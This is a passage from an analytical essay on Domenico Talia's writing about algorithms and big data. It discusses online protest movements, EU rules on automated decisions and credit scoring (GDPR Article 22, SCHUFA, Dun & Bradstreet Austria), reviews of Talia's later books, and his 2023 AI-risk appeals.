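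Talia calls for more continuous communication, and more contact between protesters should help if weak ties are the whole problem. But among the Yellow Vests, contact with radicals drove moderates away. A protest can also fade after protesters get some of what they wanted. The French government cancelled a planned rise in fuel tax less than three weeks after the first roadblocks.

Italy had a similar split in October 2026. Alvisi and Tesconi found that a single account had created a national Telegram chat and 15 regional ones within 40 minutes. Ten days later thousands demonstrated against low wages and the cost of living, and clashes with police followed in Milan, Turin and Bologna. A radical branch, Movimento 17 Ottobre, broke away and stopped posting on Telegram within five days, but it had urged its members to move to Signal, where the researchers could not follow them. The more moderate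 branch lost its original chats, rebuilt a national one within hours and kept three of the six original organisers. Its administrators in Rome and Florence then announced that they would join a trade union's general strike.

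## Talia's proposals and the Italian response

In the first chapter of *Big Data and the Computable Society*, the only remedy Talia proposes for the weaknesses of online protest is steadier communication. He doesn't say who should organise it, or whether it should grow into a party, a union or something new, so his advice comes close to just telling protesters to keep going for longer.

Talia makes two firmer demands about software in Chapter 2. He insists that people must not leave it to programs "to decide what is right for us or even what we ourselves are". He also wants protection against the irresponsible use of automated software, so that nobody who has harmed someone can avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm.

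The demand about blame is the stronger of the two. An algorithm carries out steps, but somebody chose to write it, buy it or act on its output. This remains true of software that learns its own rules. Nobody told Mossbridge's program which electrode to rely on, but if a school used that program to fail a pupil, the school would still have made a choice. A manager who doesn't understand a score can still be responsible for using it. Talia leaves open how to divide the responsibility when one company writes the program, another supplies the data and a third uses the result.

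Talia is less clear about what he means by keeping the decision about "what is right for us" away from programs. He accepts that algorithms are necessary and useful, and a shop that recommends a camping stove also makes a small judgement about what is right for the customer. He presumably has more serious decisions in mind, but he offers no evidence that people make those better than software does, and loan officers have prejudices and bad days. A better reason for wanting a human is that an applicant can argue with one and demand an explanation. In that case, the demand for human judgement is mostly a demand that somebody be accountable for the decision, which is Talia's earlier point about blame.

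Two other chapter titles mention possible remedies. Chapter 14's title refers to open data, which anyone may reuse, and chapter 16 is called "A Strategy of Public Innovation".

### Rodotà's "dictatorship of the algorithm"

Talia takes his legal ideas from Stefano Rodotà, a jurist who headed Italy's data protection authority from 1997 to 2005. By Talia's account, Rodotà saw the internet as a great opportunity and thought everyone had a right to the information on it, but warned of a "dictatorship of the algorithm". In the passage Talia quotes, Rodotà writes that people are losing the guarantees that should protect them from technological power and from "the expropriation of their individuality by machines".

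Rodotà then names two guarantees, which he attributes to "a European directive and many national laws". Everyone has the right to know the logic a program applies to their data, and the law prohibits decisions based only on automated processing meant to evaluate someone's personality.

The English edition garbles the end of the passage, where Rodotà warns against using algorithms as a form of "de-contributing". He probably wrote *deresponsabilizzazione*, a way for the people who use an algorithm to shed responsibility. That would fit the context, since Talia makes the same point a few lines later.

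Rodotà's warning that guarantees are vanishing seems odd when it is followed by a list of laws that contain them. He probably thought these rights existed on paper but did too little in practice. Whether he was right depends on what the law lets a person do.

### What the law says

Rodotà's directive is Directive 95/46/EC, the European Union's data protection law of 1995. Article 12 gave people a right to know the logic involved in automated processing of their data, at least when it led to an automated decision about them. Article 15 gave them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that evaluates such things as their work, creditworthiness or reliability. (The English text of Article 15 speaks of "personal aspects"; the word "personality" comes from the Italian one.)

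Rodotà's summary makes the directive sound stricter than it was. Article 15 applied to automated decisions only if they had legal effects or significantly affected the person. Even then, it allowed them for contracts, under certain conditions, and where a law authorised them with safeguards.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive on 25 May 2018, ten months before the English edition of Talia's book came out. Talia left Rodotà's reference to a directive as it was. Article 22 of the GDPR keeps the old right and the old threshold, although its wording no longer requires the processing to evaluate the person. A company may still leave such a decision entirely to software in three cases:

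1. The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company that controls the data.
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

Consent is new, and it is a weak protection if hardly anyone can read what they agree to, as Reviglio's figure of 201 hours a year suggests. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

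Talia's demand about blame is closest to Article 82 of the GDPR. Under that article, a company that causes damage by breaking the regulation must pay compensation unless it proves that it is not in any way responsible for what happened. A company would struggle to prove this by blaming a program it chose itself.

Most of Talia's examples fall outside Article 22. Neither an autopilot nor a chatbot that covertly argues about economic policy makes a decision about a person, and Facebook's ranking of a post would rarely affect anybody as much as being refused a loan. Article 22 is mainly useful for decisions in areas such as credit and jobs, where the case that data gives power is also strongest.

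### A refused loan

The invented bank discussed earlier had money for half of its 100,000 applicants and used a broker's score to choose which ones. Suppose Giulia is in the riskier half, so the bank's program rejects her. In that half, 14 per cent would default, so without other information about her, she has an 86 per cent chance of repaying.

Giulia asks the bank why, and the bank replies that her score was too low but can't tell her how the broker arrived at it. The broker tells her that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision, so she still has no explanation.

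The EU Court of Justice dealt with almost this situation in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), named after a large German credit agency. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

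On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The Court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation and the bank would usually not have one to give. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which companies must obey even if nobody invokes it.

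For Giulia, this means that the broker can no longer hide behind the bank, provided that the bank relied heavily on the score. The broker now needs one of the three exceptions. It will struggle to use the one for contracts, because it has no contract with her, so it needs either her explicit consent or a law that permits the scoring. (In *SCHUFA* itself, the Court left it to the German court to check whether Germany's statute on scoring was good enough.)

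Giulia still needs to find out what the score was based on. The Court addressed that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result.

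The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company could instead explain how much the result would have changed with different data. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The broker might therefore have to tell Giulia that she would have been in the safer half if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of one. If she has actually lived there for five, she can have the record corrected and apply again. That is a real gain, and the law handles such cases well.

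But if the record is correct, Giulia can ask for a human to review her case, and the reviewer will see somebody from a group in which 14 per cent default, at a bank that has already run out of money to lend. Approving her would mean refusing another applicant. She will probably repay, but refusing her is still the sensible choice for the bank. Neither ruling obliges the broker to make better forecasts or the bank to lend more. A right to an explanation helps people whose records contain mistakes much more than it helps the 43,000 good borrowers whom the bank refused on the basis of correct data and a mediocre forecast.

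The bank may also be able to avoid the *SCHUFA* ruling by having an employee consider each score alongside other documents. The Court did not set a figure for "draws strongly". An employee who follows the score 99 times in 100 surely draws strongly on it, but it is unclear whether one who follows it 70 times does.

Rodotà's two guarantees are nevertheless stronger now than when he wrote, but using them still takes a lot of work. The Austrian case, about a phone contract that would have cost €120 a year, reached the Court in 2022, and the Court ruled three years later.

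### The Commission's new wording

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting part of Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new text would list the cases in which a company may leave a decision entirely to software, whereas the current text gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions and then lists exceptions. The three cases are the same as the current exceptions, but the one for contracts would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

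The change matters because the word "necessary" in the 2018 wording lets Giulia argue that her bank doesn't need a fully automated decision, since banks employed people to assess borrowers for centuries. The proposal would remove that argument, but she would keep her right to ask for a human afterwards. It would help the broker less, because the broker would still have no contract with her. The Commission's proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt it.

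### Reviews of the sequel, silence on the book

The Italian press seems to have paid little attention to *La società calcolabile e i big data*, and no review in a newspaper, magazine or journal has come to light. The southern Italian newspaper Il Quotidiano del Sud (2023) lists the book among Talia's works at the end of an article about his childhood memoir. Mazzotti recommends it in one line. The notice of *Big Data and the Computable Society* on The Living Library, a website about governance and data, repeats the publisher's description. None of the three discusses Talia's account of the brain-wave study or his view of online protest.

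The only reviews are of his next book on the subject, *L'impero dell'algoritmo* ("The empire of the algorithm"), which Rubbettino published in 2021. The reviewer in La Ragione is grateful to Talia for explaining things clearly and for showing that readers needn't be mathematicians to see why algorithms matter. The book opens with prehistoric people lighting a fire. The series of actions they needed to get a flame and keep it going was an algorithm, although nobody wrote it down.

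The same reviewer writes that algorithms learn from users and take them where they seem to want to go, which is "a bit like saying" that algorithms send users where the algorithms have decided. This confuses predicting what users want with steering them, and a reader of the 2018 book could easily make the same mistake.

Mazzotti, writing in the online newspaper L'AntiDiplomatico in November 2023, calls the sequel excellent and very readable. He is drawn to its politics and quotes Talia's description of a new technological elite as the *razza padrona* (roughly, "ruling breed") of billions of lives. He also quotes Talia's complaint that only a few digital giants know what people are buying and selling in the data market and what it is really worth. He adds his own opinions, such as that commercial interests have stopped today's science from being true science.

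The review is of little use for checking Talia's reasoning. It does not weigh any of his claims against evidence, and it wrongly credits the mathematician David Hilbert with the statement that no mechanical method can always settle whether a mathematical claim is true. Hilbert hoped that there was such a method, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there isn't. The review cites a page in Talia's book for the statement, so it is unclear whether the error originated in the book or the review.

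### Knowledge as a remedy

The sequel also adds a remedy. Mazzotti quotes Talia's wish to "imagine a civic and ethical use of new technologies" and concludes that this requires spreading knowledge about them. *Narrazioni e tecnologie* (Talia, 2022), an essay in the journal *Giornale di storia*, argues for the same idea more fully.

The essay starts from the media theorist Lev Manovich's 2001 argument that the database had become the characteristic cultural form of the computer age. A novelist chooses one sequence of words for every reader to start from, whereas a database stores pieces that form a sequence only when somebody makes a search. The reader therefore does part of the author's work, which in principle gives readers more freedom. Talia adds that only readers who know how the database works have a real choice, and that somebody else chooses for the rest.

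Talia's best example is Facebook's News Feed. Users write the posts, and the company's algorithm arranges them into what he calls a social "novel", by a logic the users don't know. He concludes that people will have to decide whether to govern the database or let it govern them, and that to govern it they must study it. He ends with Francis Bacon's maxim that people can do as much as they know.

Bacon was writing about nature, and his maxim applies less well to Facebook. Someone who understands exactly how the News Feed ranks posts still can't change the ranking, because the company controls it. Nor can people simply decide to study it. The customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* had to go to court to find out how a company had judged her. Talia is right that ignorance makes people easier to manipulate, but knowledge does little to change their position unless they also have some legal or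 political power over the data holder.

Talia extends the argument in two directions in *From Algorithms to Thinking Machines* (2023), published in English by the Association for Computing Machinery. According to its abstract, the book discusses how governments and autocratic regimes, as well as companies, exploit algorithms to influence people, laws and markets. It also covers value alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human values, and ways of building such values into algorithms.

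Talia's remedy in the 2018 book was to stop software from deciding what is right for people, whereas building human values into a program is an attempt to make it decide well. The two can go together, for example if a program with good values advises a human who makes the final decision. But the better the program gets, the harder it becomes to explain why the human should overrule it, and the 2018 book is little help here because it insists on human judgement without arguing for it.

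### Two appeals in 2023

Talia also voiced his worries outside his books. In March 2023 he joined Elon Musk and more than a thousand others in signing an open letter to ask AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Rociola quotes him at length in *L'appello di Musk e mille esperti*, an article for La Repubblica. Talia said that innovation can't be stopped but that this was an exceptional case, because even the people who made these systems didn't know what the systems could do. He added that the big private companies cared only about Wall Street.

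He feared that GPT-5, the successor to OpenAI's newest model at the time, might be ready within a few months. OpenAI released it more than two years later, in August 2025. He also asked Rociola who controls the answers chatbots give and who can stop them from spreading disinformation. This is a harder version of the 2018 book's problem of blame, because the makers of a chatbot may be unable to explain a particular answer, whereas a bank can at least find out from its broker how a score was produced.

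Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies the March letter had asked to pause. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology website, reports that Talia signed too, and repeats the reasons he gave to the news service TGCOM24. He was worried about the manipulation of information on a global scale, unchecked decisions with social consequences, robot soldiers and the replacement of human workers.

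That list does not include extinction. Talia spoke of harm to "part of the human race", and his first two reasons closely match the 2018 book. The book also makes a more drastic claim, that algorithms could one day "take the upper hand over the whole of humanity", but only in passing and without argument. Talia returns to a more familiar danger in his 2026 work on data brokers.
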